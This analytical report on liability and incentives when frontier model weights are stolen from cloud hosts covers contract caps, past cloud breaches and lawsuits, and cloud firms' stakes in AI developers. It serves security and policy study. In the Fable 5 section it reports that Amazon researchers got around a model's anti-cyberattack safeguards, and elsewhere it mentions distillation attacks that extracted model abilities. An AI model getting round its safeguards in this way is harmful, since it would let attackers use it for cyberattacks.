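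With both clauses in place, the large developer's host would bear only about 1.5% of the loss, despite a cap of $15 billion. That is close to the 1% the capped host bears in the earlier numerical example. Readers of a newspaper report about a huge cap would therefore learn little about how much the host has at stake.

The details of AWS's formula could make the cap much lower. If the theft happened after a single monthly payment, the cap would be $1.25 billion. If the flaw was in a storage service that made up 1% of the bill, a full year's fees for that service would be $150 million, half of the large developer's direct losses. The cap also covers all claims under the agreement combined, so there wouldn't be a new cap for a second theft.

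This formula makes little sense for Amazon Bedrock, where the developer is the supplier. A cap based on the developer's payments to AWS could be close to zero. The two companies presumably use some other measure, such as the developer's share of the revenue, but those contracts aren't public.

### The argument over caps

*Salesforce, Workday, and SuccessFactors Failing to Bear the Risk of Data Theft*, an article from around 2014 by the consulting firm UpperEdge, lists cloud providers' usual arguments for capping their liability. Providers argue that nobody can guarantee protection against hackers and that covering the losses would be prohibitively expensive. They add that customers know their own needs and can buy suitable insurance, and that providers already have to maintain excellent security to stay in business.

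Customers respond that the provider controls the security. UpperEdge compares this argument to product liability. When goods were simple, buyers could inspect them and bore the risk of defects. As radios and cars became too complicated to inspect, the law moved the risk to manufacturers, who controlled production and could spread the cost of insurance over all their customers. By this reasoning, cloud providers should pay for breaches too. UpperEdge doesn't take a side, partly because cloud customers are businesses that can afford their own insurance.

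The article is about finished software, but its argument about control also applies well to Bedrock. It applies less well to bare metal, where the developer could itself cause the breach. Still, even a bare-metal customer can't vet the host's staff or repair its firmware, so there is a good case for making the host pay for failures in those layers.

Providers also set their prices on the assumption that caps will hold, which matters much more for the small developer in the example than for the large one. If each theft had a 1% chance of happening in a given year, covering the small developer's full loss would cost the host an average of $320,000 a year, more than half of the $600,000 it receives in fees. No provider could do that at near current prices. Covering the large developer's full loss would cost an average of $203 million a year, about 1.4% of $15 billion in fees. A price increase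 of that size looks affordable, at least on average.

The host would pay nothing for years and then perhaps $20 billion at once, rather than an average amount each year. One flaw in its machines could also expose several developers at the same time. Insurers dislike risks this large and this closely linked, and even a group of them probably wouldn't cover the whole amount. This is the best argument for a cap on liability, but it doesn't justify excluding lost profits altogether. A host could accept liability for lost profits up to an amount it could pay.

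The argument that customers know the value of their own data is also much stronger for small developers than for large ones. AWS can't tell which of its thousands of small customers has a file worth $30 million. But CoreWeave knows what OpenAI keeps on its machines, and the two companies could agree on a value in advance.

A developer also can't recover more than its host can pay. Amazon could survive a claim for $20 billion, but a neocloud might not. Law Insider's list of CoreWeave's filings includes several secured loan agreements, and secured lenders would normally collect before a customer that had won a lawsuit. Even if OpenAI has an uncapped claim for breach of confidentiality, it might have to collect from a bankrupt company that was still running some of OpenAI's models.

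## Who paid after earlier breaches

As of December 2026, no developer and host are publicly known to have had to divide the loss from stolen frontier weights. In the leaks that RAND counted, the developers had already given copies to outsiders. The latest large copying campaign to become public involved distillation, not weights. In September, three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had used distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

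A theft of weights may have stayed secret, or a developer and its host may have settled one privately. So the best available evidence on who pays comes from thefts of other data and from two lawsuits against suppliers that aren't cloud hosts. The table includes only public costs.

| Case | Where the failure was | Cost to the customer | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One on AWS, 2019 | Mostly the customer's settings | $270 million in a fine and a settlement | None known |
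| Microsoft's hosted email, 2023 | Microsoft's login system | Stolen emails; no public total | No known fine or damages |
| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Customers' stolen passwords, with an optional safeguard switched off | At least $41 million in settlements | Unknown; lawsuits continue |
| Clorox and Cognizant, 2023 | The supplier's help desk, according to Clorox | About $380 million, according to Clorox | Undecided |
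| Delta and CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike's software update | About $500 million, according to Delta | $196 million in expenses from the whole outage |

### Capital One and Amazon

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, found a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured on a machine it rented from AWS. Thompson got the firewall to pass a request to AWS's metadata service, which gives each machine temporary login credentials. The service didn't distinguish outside requests from the machine's own, so it returned the credentials. Capital One had given the firewall permission to read far more stored data than it needed, so Thompson could use the credentials to copy records on about 106 million people. The bank found out four months later from an outsider's email.

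AWS blamed the firewall settings and the excessive permissions, which were both Capital One's responsibility. When two US senators asked regulators to investigate Amazon, the company replied that the metadata service trick was only one of several steps and that the thief could have used other methods. Rich argues that AWS was still partly responsible because it could have made such mistakes much less likely. Rich had been teaching the metadata service trick in a training class for a year before the breach.

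Capital One paid nearly all the known costs. A bank regulator fined it $80 million in 2020 for moving to the cloud without assessing the risks properly. Customers sued Capital One and Amazon, and a judge let some claims against Amazon proceed. In 2022, Capital One agreed to a $190 million settlement that also ended the claims against Amazon. It isn't public whether Amazon contributed. Capital One had up to $400 million of cyber insurance with a $10 million deductible, so its insurers may have borne much of the settlement.

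In November 2019, AWS introduced a version of the metadata service that would have blocked this attack in most cases, but customers had to switch it on. AWS did not let them make it the default for all new machines in an account until March 2024. A developer that gave one program too much access to its checkpoints would be in much the same position as Capital One. It would have a good argument that its cloud provider could have made the mistake harder to make, but it would be unlikely to recover any money.

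### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

The Microsoft case is a better guide to what happens when a cloud provider fails to stop state-backed hackers. A hacking group linked to the Chinese state obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens forged with it also opened business and government mailboxes. Good passwords and a second login step did not protect customers.

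The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion and published its report in 2024. It counted 22 organizations and more than 500 people as victims, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing old consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage. A developer faces the same choice between security and uptime when a patch requires restarting a training cluster.

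The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own rule to look for unusual access. A customer with a cheaper license would have lacked those logs, and the board criticized Microsoft for charging for them.

No regulator is known to have fined Microsoft over the intrusion, and no victim is known to have won damages. Microsoft's cloud revenue rose 23% in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. That month, the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the board's report.

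Microsoft faced almost no legal liability for the intrusion, but it evidently spent a lot on security after a public investigation embarrassed it. Within weeks of disclosing the intrusion, it agreed to give more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge. Later it moved its signing keys into better-protected hardware and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. By September 2024, it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security program. At $200,000 per engineer, that would cost $6.8 billion a year, far more than the victims could plausibly have won in court. Some of those engineers would have done security work anyway, and a Russian intrusion in early 2024 added to the pressure.

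The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, so a similar investigation may not follow the next intrusion.

### Snowflake's customers

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyze data. In 2024, thieves logged in to many of its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had collected from the computers of employees and contractors. The accounts didn't require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. The thieves took data from at least 165 organizations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). The data concerned more than 500 million people, according to an estimate on the court's page for the *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*.

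Rich thought in June 2024 that Snowflake had done nothing wrong but would suffer anyway. The people whose data leaked blamed both Snowflake and its customers. The *Gianne v Neiman Marcus complaint* (2024) alleged that Snowflake knew the risk, didn't automatically require multi-factor authentication, and advertised that customers didn't need to set up additional security.

Plaintiffs suing Snowflake are using its shared-responsibility model as part of their case. The judges who combined the lawsuits noted a common allegation that Snowflake operates under such a model and is therefore "jointly responsible" with its customers. Cloud providers publish these models partly to show where their duties end. If the plaintiffs succeed in using one to establish a duty, lawyers may want to rewrite the lists of responsibilities that providers publish.

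Several Snowflake customers have settled. Mealey's, a legal news publisher, lists final approvals for two retailers' settlements, $10 million from Advance Auto Parts and $3.5 million from Neiman Marcus. AT&T agreed to pay $28 million for this breach as part of a larger settlement. In December 2025, the court permanently dismissed the claims against Snowflake by the plaintiffs who had settled with the two retailers, at the joint request of Snowflake and those plaintiffs. The *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) mentions no payment by Snowflake, though it might have made one privately. If Snowflake paid nothing, the retailers' payments also secured its release from these claims, much as Capital One's settlement ended the claims against Amazon.

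The remaining claims are moving slowly. In October 2025, the judge refused to dismiss consumers' claims under laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts (MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward*, 2025). Parents and students in Los Angeles could also proceed with negligence claims against Snowflake (Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025). In mid-2026, the two sides were still arguing over evidence, and a panel of judges was still adding cases to the litigation.

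In July 2024, soon after the thefts became public, Snowflake let administrators require multi-factor authentication for all their users. It made this the default for human users of new accounts that October, and in December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins. Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. Snowflake's *Product revenue of $1.33 billion in the first quarter* (2026) reports growth of 34% over the year before. The company might have grown faster without the breach, but that figure shows no clear sign of lasting harm.

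### Two lawsuits over contract limits

In August 2023, someone phoned the help desk that the outsourcing company Cognizant ran for Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, and asked for login credentials. Cognizant's staff "handed the credentials right over," according to Clorox's complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity. Clorox is suing for about $380 million, mostly for lost business.

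Clorox and Cognizant's 2013 contract capped damages and excluded consequential damages, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton, explains that the court declined to strike Clorox's $380 million claim at the outset because of these exceptions. The court also treated resetting passwords as a critical security function, not low-level administrative work. In March 2026, the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). No verdict or settlement has been reported since.

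This is encouraging for a developer whose host lets a thief in through a basic mistake. But at this stage the court had to assume that Clorox's allegations were true, and Cognizant may still win. The case is also in California, whereas New York's stricter test for gross negligence would apply to CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta.

Delta's lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike concerns an outage rather than a breach, but it raises the same question about caps. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Gizmodo reported that Delta canceled 7,000 flights and estimates that it lost $550 million, less $50 million it saved on fuel. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let the airline try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).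 Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer.

News reports differed on which company the ruling favored. Reuters wrote that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed the most serious claims and that the contract would probably cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would recover no more than "single-digit millions of dollars." Whether a court calls the mistake negligent or grossly negligent could therefore change the payment fiftyfold or more. The companies were still exchanging evidence in mid-2026, according to a quarterly filing by CrowdStrike (2026).

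Delta also has to show how much of its loss was CrowdStrike's fault. Nobody disputes what crashed the computers, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

Passengers sued the supplier, CrowdStrike, but a judge dismissed the case because federal airline law barred their claims. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May 2026. Passengers can still pursue some claims against Delta, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026). US regulators also investigated the airline over the disruption and closed the case in June.

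CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and its later quarterly filing put its expenses from the outage at $196 million through April 2026, after insurance. That is under 4% of the $5.4 billion that the largest US companies lost, as estimated by Parametrix, an insurer that specializes in cloud outages. The $196 million excludes the free products CrowdStrike gave customers, and much of it probably went to lawyers. CrowdStrike also offered some customers settlements, which it described as immaterial in size and fully covered by insurance.

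Some customers may have recovered more than the public court cases suggest. United Airlines' cyber insurer argues that third parties have already fully compensated the airline for the outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. But the insurer is trying to avoid paying, and the article doesn't identify those third parties.

### Following the loss from stolen weights

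After a theft of weights, the developer's largest commercial loss would probably be its lead over competitors. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month more than it would if a competitor had an equally good model, and a thief gives a competitor that model six months early. The developer loses $6 billion, nearly all of it in profits, which cloud contracts usually exclude from the damages a customer can recover. Even without that exclusion, the developer would have to prove when the competitor would have caught up on its own, which is hard in a field where good models appear every few months.

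If an intelligence agency steals the model and uses it only for its own cyberattacks, the developer may lose no sales and so have almost no provable loss, although this may be the most dangerous kind of theft for everyone else. Even a contract that made the host pay for all of the developer's losses would therefore give the host little extra reason to prevent such a theft.

The developer could sue the thief for stealing trade secrets, but a foreign government is generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. In 2019, a federal judge cited this immunity in dismissing the Democratic National Committee's case against Russia over the committee's hacked emails. An exception for commercial activity might apply if a state passed the weights to one of its companies. The developer would still need to find assets that a court could seize.

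Suing a company is easier, but even a strong case can recover only a small part of the loss. The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel recruited an engineer at an Austrian subsidiary of American Superconductor, its US supplier, to copy the software that ran its turbines. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the court put the supplier's loss at more than $550 million. Sinovel settled for $57.5 million, about a tenth of that. Prosecutors had an advantage because turbines running the copied software were in Massachusetts. They would lack that advantage against a company that ran stolen weights only on servers in China.

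That leaves the host, and the developer would have to prove that the host's failure caused the theft. In the Microsoft case, investigators couldn't establish how the hackers got the key, even though Microsoft, whose systems had failed, cooperated. Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023 and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Establishing the cause would probably be even harder if the logs were divided between a developer and a host.

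Courts can force companies to produce evidence, but it takes time. In July 2026, two years after the Snowflake thefts, the judge in the resulting litigation ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material from its investigation of the breach and records of its security spending, and fined it $5,000 for abusing the process, according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. A developer suing its host should expect similar demands, since the host will want to show that the developer's own security was weak.

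If several hosts have copies of the model, the developer also has to prove which host's copy the thief took. In an ordinary civil case, it must show that a particular host was more likely than not the source. If five hosts had identical copies and each had a 20% chance of being the source, the developer would lose against all five. It could make slightly different changes to each host's copy so that it could trace a stolen one. But it would need to obtain the stolen copy, and an intelligence agency that took the model is unlikely to publish it.

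Consumer lawsuits probably wouldn't fill the gap either. Such lawsuits led to the largest payment in the Capital One case and most of the pressure on Snowflake, because thieves had taken millions of people's personal data. Stealing Claude's weights doesn't by itself expose any customer's records. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock could complain that the thief can now study the model for weaknesses, but it would struggle to put a dollar amount on the harm.

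Victims of later attacks that used the stolen model would have the hardest case. They would need to show that the attackers used the model, that it made a difference to the attack, and that the developer or host had a legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. CoreWeave's promise to cover outsiders' claims against OpenAI would do little for victims who can't win such claims. If an attack planned with stolen weights shut down a hospital's computers for a week, the hospital or its insurer would most likely bear the cost.

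### Improvement after cheap failures

AWS, Microsoft, Snowflake and CrowdStrike all improved their products after these failures, although their known payments to the people harmed were small or zero. CrowdStrike, for example, now releases such updates in stages and lets customers delay them. These improvements are evidence against the simplest version of the double moral hazard argument, in which a supplier that pays little does nothing. They fit better with the numerical example in which a host with capped liability still has a lot of other business to lose.

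But concern for their reputations led these companies to fix problems after a failure, which is much less useful than preventing the first one. The method Thompson used to exploit AWS's metadata service was already public knowledge. By 2024, multi-factor authentication was old technology and software companies ordinarily released updates in stages. A provider that fixes its defaults after a breach can protect the next customer's data, but the fix doesn't help a developer whose weights are already in another country.

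Most of the repairs were also fairly cheap for the provider. A stricter default mainly causes customers some inconvenience, though Rich notes that providers worry about slowing down buyers and users. The expensive exception was Microsoft's program, which followed a government investigation and hearings in Congress. Shielded rooms and two-person staffing at every site seem closer in cost to Microsoft's program than to a new login setting, so a host may need similar pressure before it pays for them.

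The threat of losing customers may also be weaker than the providers' defenders assume. Snowflake grew, and CrowdStrike (2026) reported record growth in new recurring revenue for a first quarter, less than two years after the outage. Customers may have stayed because the companies fixed the problems, or because switching was expensive. A developer with a cluster of 100,000 chips at one host would find switching even harder.

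These famous cases probably make providers look more responsive than they usually are. Each failure became public, affected many people and involved well-known companies, so the pressure to improve was unusually strong. By contrast, SemiAnalysis tested neoclouds and found known flaws that providers had left unfixed for years, apparently without any public failure to force a repair.

The selection of cases may also understate how often providers paid. Suppliers usually prefer to settle privately, so public rulings cover the cases in which the two sides couldn't agree. Providers may have paid customers after breaches that never became public. A fairer test would compare providers that had a breach with similar providers that didn't, and check whose security improved more over the following years. Insurers that cover many cloud customers may have the claims records for this, but they have little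 reason to publish them.

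## Cloud companies as shareholders of AI developers

A cloud company that owns part of a developer loses money when the developer's value falls, whatever their contract says about liability. If stolen weights made Anthropic worth $100 billion less, Amazon would lose more than $14 billion on its shares, even if nobody sued it or proved how the thief got in. Several cloud companies own such stakes, but some of them also sell competing models, so a setback for the developer could also bring them customers.

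### Who owns what

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which gives stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. The stakes are now about 14.5% and 13.3%, because the banks that ran the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares (Anthropic, 2026).

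Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic is larger than its shareholding. It also owns notes, a form of loan to Anthropic, that convert into a fixed number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors reports that converting all of them would bring Amazon to 23.6% of the company. A 12% ownership cap, presumably measured on a wider count of shares, limits how many can convert at once, and Amazon chose not to waive it. The remaining notes would return roughly $5 billion in cash if they never converted but are worth about $128 billion as shares, so their value rises and falls almost exactly as the shares' value does.

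Neither company has a say in running Anthropic, because both hold Class N stock, which has no vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of this class are mainly strategic business partners, and the shares generally convert to voting stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors.

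Microsoft bought $1 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, less than 0.1% of the company, although Nolan (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had committed $5 billion in late 2025. Its stake in OpenAI is much larger. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft owned about 27%, worth some $135 billion. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so the percentage is probably lower now. Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board and gave up a non-voting observer's seat in 2024. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it immediately, which makes it a shareholder in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

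| Host and developer | Stake | Value of the stake | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.5%, or about 23% with the notes | $161 billion, or $289 billion with the notes | at least $110.0 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.3% | $147 billion | at least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | under 0.1% from the November purchase | $1 billion | at least $47.2 billion |
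| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 27% in October 2025 | $135 billion at the time | $250 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI | about 6% if it invests the full amount | up to $50 billion | about $138 billion |
| CoreWeave or SpaceX in Anthropic | none publicly known | none | up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, reportedly $6.8 billion for CoreWeave |

At the offering price, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are each worth more than the minimum that Anthropic must pay them over their full contracts, so both companies have more to lose as shareholders than as cloud providers. Microsoft has more to lose as a cloud provider, because its shares in Anthropic are worth less than its contract minimum.

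### The effect on the numerical example

In the earlier numerical example, a theft costs the developer and host a combined 1,000. Each company spends on protection until the probability that its layer fails falls to 1 divided by the loss it bears. A host with a liability cap of 10 spends nothing, so its layer fails 10% of the time.

Suppose the host also owns 15% of the developer, which is close to Amazon's stake. After the host's payment of 10, the developer has lost 990, so the host bears

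10 + 0.15 × 990 = 158.5

and reduces its layer's probability of failure to 1/158.5, or about 0.6%. This costs it only 2.8. The joint cost falls from 106 to 14.7, not far above the lowest possible figure of 11.2.

If the host also sells a competing model and gains 100 from the developer's setback, its net loss from a theft is only 58.5. Its layer then fails about 1.7% of the time, and the joint cost, excluding the host's gain, rises to about 24. A gain of 148.5, or 15% of the developer's loss, cancels the effect of the host's 15% stake. A stake therefore makes a host more careful only if the percentage of the developer it owns is larger than the percentage of the developer's loss it would gain as a competitor. If the gain exceeded 158.5, the host would profit from a theft.

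A cloud provider's stake also has to be fairly large to give it enough reason to protect a developer's models. If a provider owned 0.1% of Anthropic, as Microsoft does, and had no other incentive, its layer of security would still fail about 9% of the time.

### How ownership gets around Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom showed that two parties can't both face the whole loss if they merely divide it between them. When the host owns 15% of the developer, the developer's managers face a loss of 990 and the host's managers face 158.5, for a total of 1,148.5, which is more than the theft costs. The total is higher, even though no outsider has added money, because both sets of managers take the host's part of the developer's loss into account. The developer's managers do so because they try to protect the value of the whole company, including the host's stake.

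The overlap grows with the host's stake in the developer. If the host owned all of the developer, it would bear 10 + 990 = 1,000, and the problem would disappear, as it does for Google when it runs Gemini in its own data centers.

None of this requires voting rights, because non-voting shares lose as much value as voting ones. Voting rights could even be harmful, since a host with influence over the board might discourage the developer from moving to a competing host after a security failure.

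A stake in the developer also gives a cloud company a reason to protect the developer's models when nobody can tell which host was at fault for a theft. Liability and lost reputation affect a host only if someone discovers the theft and traces it to that host, but a shareholder loses money as soon as the developer's business suffers. A stake gives Amazon no reason to prevent a theft by an intelligence agency that only uses Claude in secret, because that wouldn't hurt the developer's business.

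Stakes are also less effective for defenses that can't be built in part. In the earlier example, a defense cost 200 and cut the chance of a theft by 30 percentage points. A host with a 15% stake would save about 48 by building it, so it still wouldn't build it alone. The developer would have to pay the host about 180 to build it, compared with 197 if the host owned nothing. The difference is small because the host, as a shareholder, bears 15% of any payment the developer makes to it.

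### Whether the loss reaches security managers

The example treats each company as a single decision-maker, but Amazon's shareholders don't set the budget for data center guards. Amazon was worth about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2025, so its $289 billion interest in Anthropic is around a tenth of Amazon's value. If a theft made Anthropic worth 10% less, Amazon would lose about $29 billion. A chief executive should be willing to spend $1 billion to make that loss 5 percentage points less likely.

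But $29 billion is only about 1% of Amazon's market value. If it were lost, a security manager with $200,000 in Amazon stock would lose about $2,000, and that manager probably has much more to gain by avoiding outages and staying within budget. The stake affects the manager's work only if executives account for it when they set budgets, targets or pay, as Microsoft did with security after the 2023 intrusion.

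Amazon's executives notice the company's investment in Anthropic. By Lichtenberg's account, Amazon's holdings in private companies gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly because of Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in one quarter. But those gains came from investors' growing enthusiasm for AI, and an executive could easily think that data-center security doesn't affect the share price.

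The terms on which hosts invest could influence managers more directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes financing contracts in which Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue and Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity is delivered. Anthropic redacted the exact targets. Neither condition concerns protecting model weights, and rewarding fast delivery may make security worse, since one provider in SemiAnalysis's tests blamed a missing protection on haste. The same contracts could withhold some of the money until a site passed a security inspection.

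Cloud companies can also sell their shares. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the shares Google and Microsoft bought in November are not covered by a lock-up agreement, the usual promise not to sell for some months after an offering. Anthropic's contracts with both companies run into 2033, and the companies' stakes could be much smaller by then.

### Hosts with competing models

Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." It adds that they may put their own computing needs, or those of other developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

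The cloud providers also earn money when customers buy Claude. Customers who buy through the providers' marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The providers keep a fee on those sales and charge rent for many of the machines that run Claude.

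Google probably has more mixed motives than Amazon. Its Gemini models compete directly with Claude for business customers, and it could plausibly win more than 13% of whatever Anthropic lost, in which case its stake in Anthropic would not make it more careful. Amazon's Nova models are weaker competitors, so most of the customers who left Anthropic would go elsewhere. Some would go to OpenAI, but Amazon would own only about 6% of that gain, compared with about 23% of Anthropic's loss. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, is more skeptical of Amazon. He argues that a setback for the leading developer doesn't hurt Amazon much, because Amazon is behind in the race to build the best models.

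The gain also depends on who steals the model. If a foreign company used Claude's weights to sell a cheap equivalent, Google and Amazon would lose customers for Gemini and Nova too. A host with competing models might then want to prevent the theft more than a host without them would.

### Amazon and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon helped set off the government order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based partly on unnamed sources. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott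 Bessent. He did so that day and added that other developers' models worried him too.

The next day, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored them on July 1.

At least five companies besides Amazon called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon may have been responding to a request, since an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked it for feedback on the model, as cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).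 Amazon's only public comment was that governments often consult it about security risks.

People also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source close to the government blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding instead of fixing the flaw or pausing access.

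The episode counts somewhat against the idea that a big shareholder will put the developer's interests first. It isn't evidence about how well Amazon protects Claude's weights, because the flaw was in the model's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was selling Fable 5 through Bedrock. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the existing tension between Anthropic and the administration. He raised the flaw anyway, whether out of concern, because of Amazon's relationship with the government, or because Amazon competes with Anthropic. But he may not have expected such a drastic response, and the damage to Amazon's investment didn't last. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the November offering price.

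The episode is more encouraging about disclosure. A host that owns shares in a developer has a reason to keep a theft quiet, since the news would lower the value of those shares. Amazon told Anthropic and the government about a problem that was likely to hurt its investment. This was an easy case, though, because the fault was Anthropic's. If thieves had come in through an Amazon data center, Amazon would also have had its own reputation to protect.

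### Technology rights and extra copies

Some investments come with rights to the developer's technology. Under the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods can end sooner, but that category excludes model weights, architecture and the code for running models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those. It can therefore run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot.

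A license like this removes most of the motive for the theft that Habryka worried about, because a host has little reason to steal a model it may legally use. But the license also means more copies of the weights and more people authorized to read them, at a company whose login systems and hiring OpenAI doesn't control. A host without such rights has no need to let any of its staff read the weights. In the numerical example, every additional place with a readable copy is another layer that can fail. If it has a 0.5% chance of failing, it adds 5 to the expected loss, nearly half of the lowest possible joint cost.

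Amazon and Google have no publicly known license this broad from Anthropic. Selling Claude through their clouds puts copies on their machines, but they could sell it without owning shares in Anthropic. The extra exposure comes from license rights and distribution deals, so a developer could sell ordinary stock to a cloud provider without creating more copies of its models.

### What hosts learn about developers

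The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three of these partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using its power to demand confidential documents. Its staff reported in January 2025, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, that the cloud companies had obtained equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to restrict what the developers did. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' clouds. The staff warned that this could make it harder for a developer to switch providers, and that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies can't get.

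The study was about competition rather than theft, and it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that none met its tests for a merger investigation. In the last decision, in March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI but did not control it. That conclusion does not establish how much a cloud company learns.

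Anthropic still considers this a risk, and warns in its prospectus that the providers may learn things about its operations that help their competing products, and that the marketplaces give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms." According to Lichtenberg, Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she led the agency, said in November that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

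Such conflicts can make theft harder to detect. A host can recognize an unusual transfer much more easily if the developer tells it when to expect the weights to move and how large the files are. But a competitor can learn from the same information that a new model is nearly ready and roughly how big it is. A developer may reasonably decide to tell a competing host less than it would tell a neutral one. The host could offer to keep its security staff separate from the people who build its models, but the developer would have trouble checking that it did.

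### CoreWeave and SpaceX

Neither CoreWeave nor SpaceX has a known stake in Anthropic. CoreWeave doesn't build its own frontier models, but SpaceX trains Grok, a direct competitor to Claude. In 2025 CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of CoreWeave stock, so OpenAI owns a small part of one of its cloud providers.

The table extends the numerical example to hosts like these. Each has a liability cap of 10 and loses 500 in other business if someone traces a theft to it. A host with a competing model gains 100 from the developer's setback whether or not anyone traces the theft.

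| Host | Layer fails, if someone always traces the theft | Layer fails, if someone traces one theft in five |
|---|---|---|
| No stake, no competing model (like CoreWeave) | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| 15% stake, no competing model | 0.15% | 0.4% |
| 15% stake and a competing model (like Amazon or Google) | 0.18% | 0.7% |
| Competing model, no stake (like SpaceX) | 0.24% | 10% |

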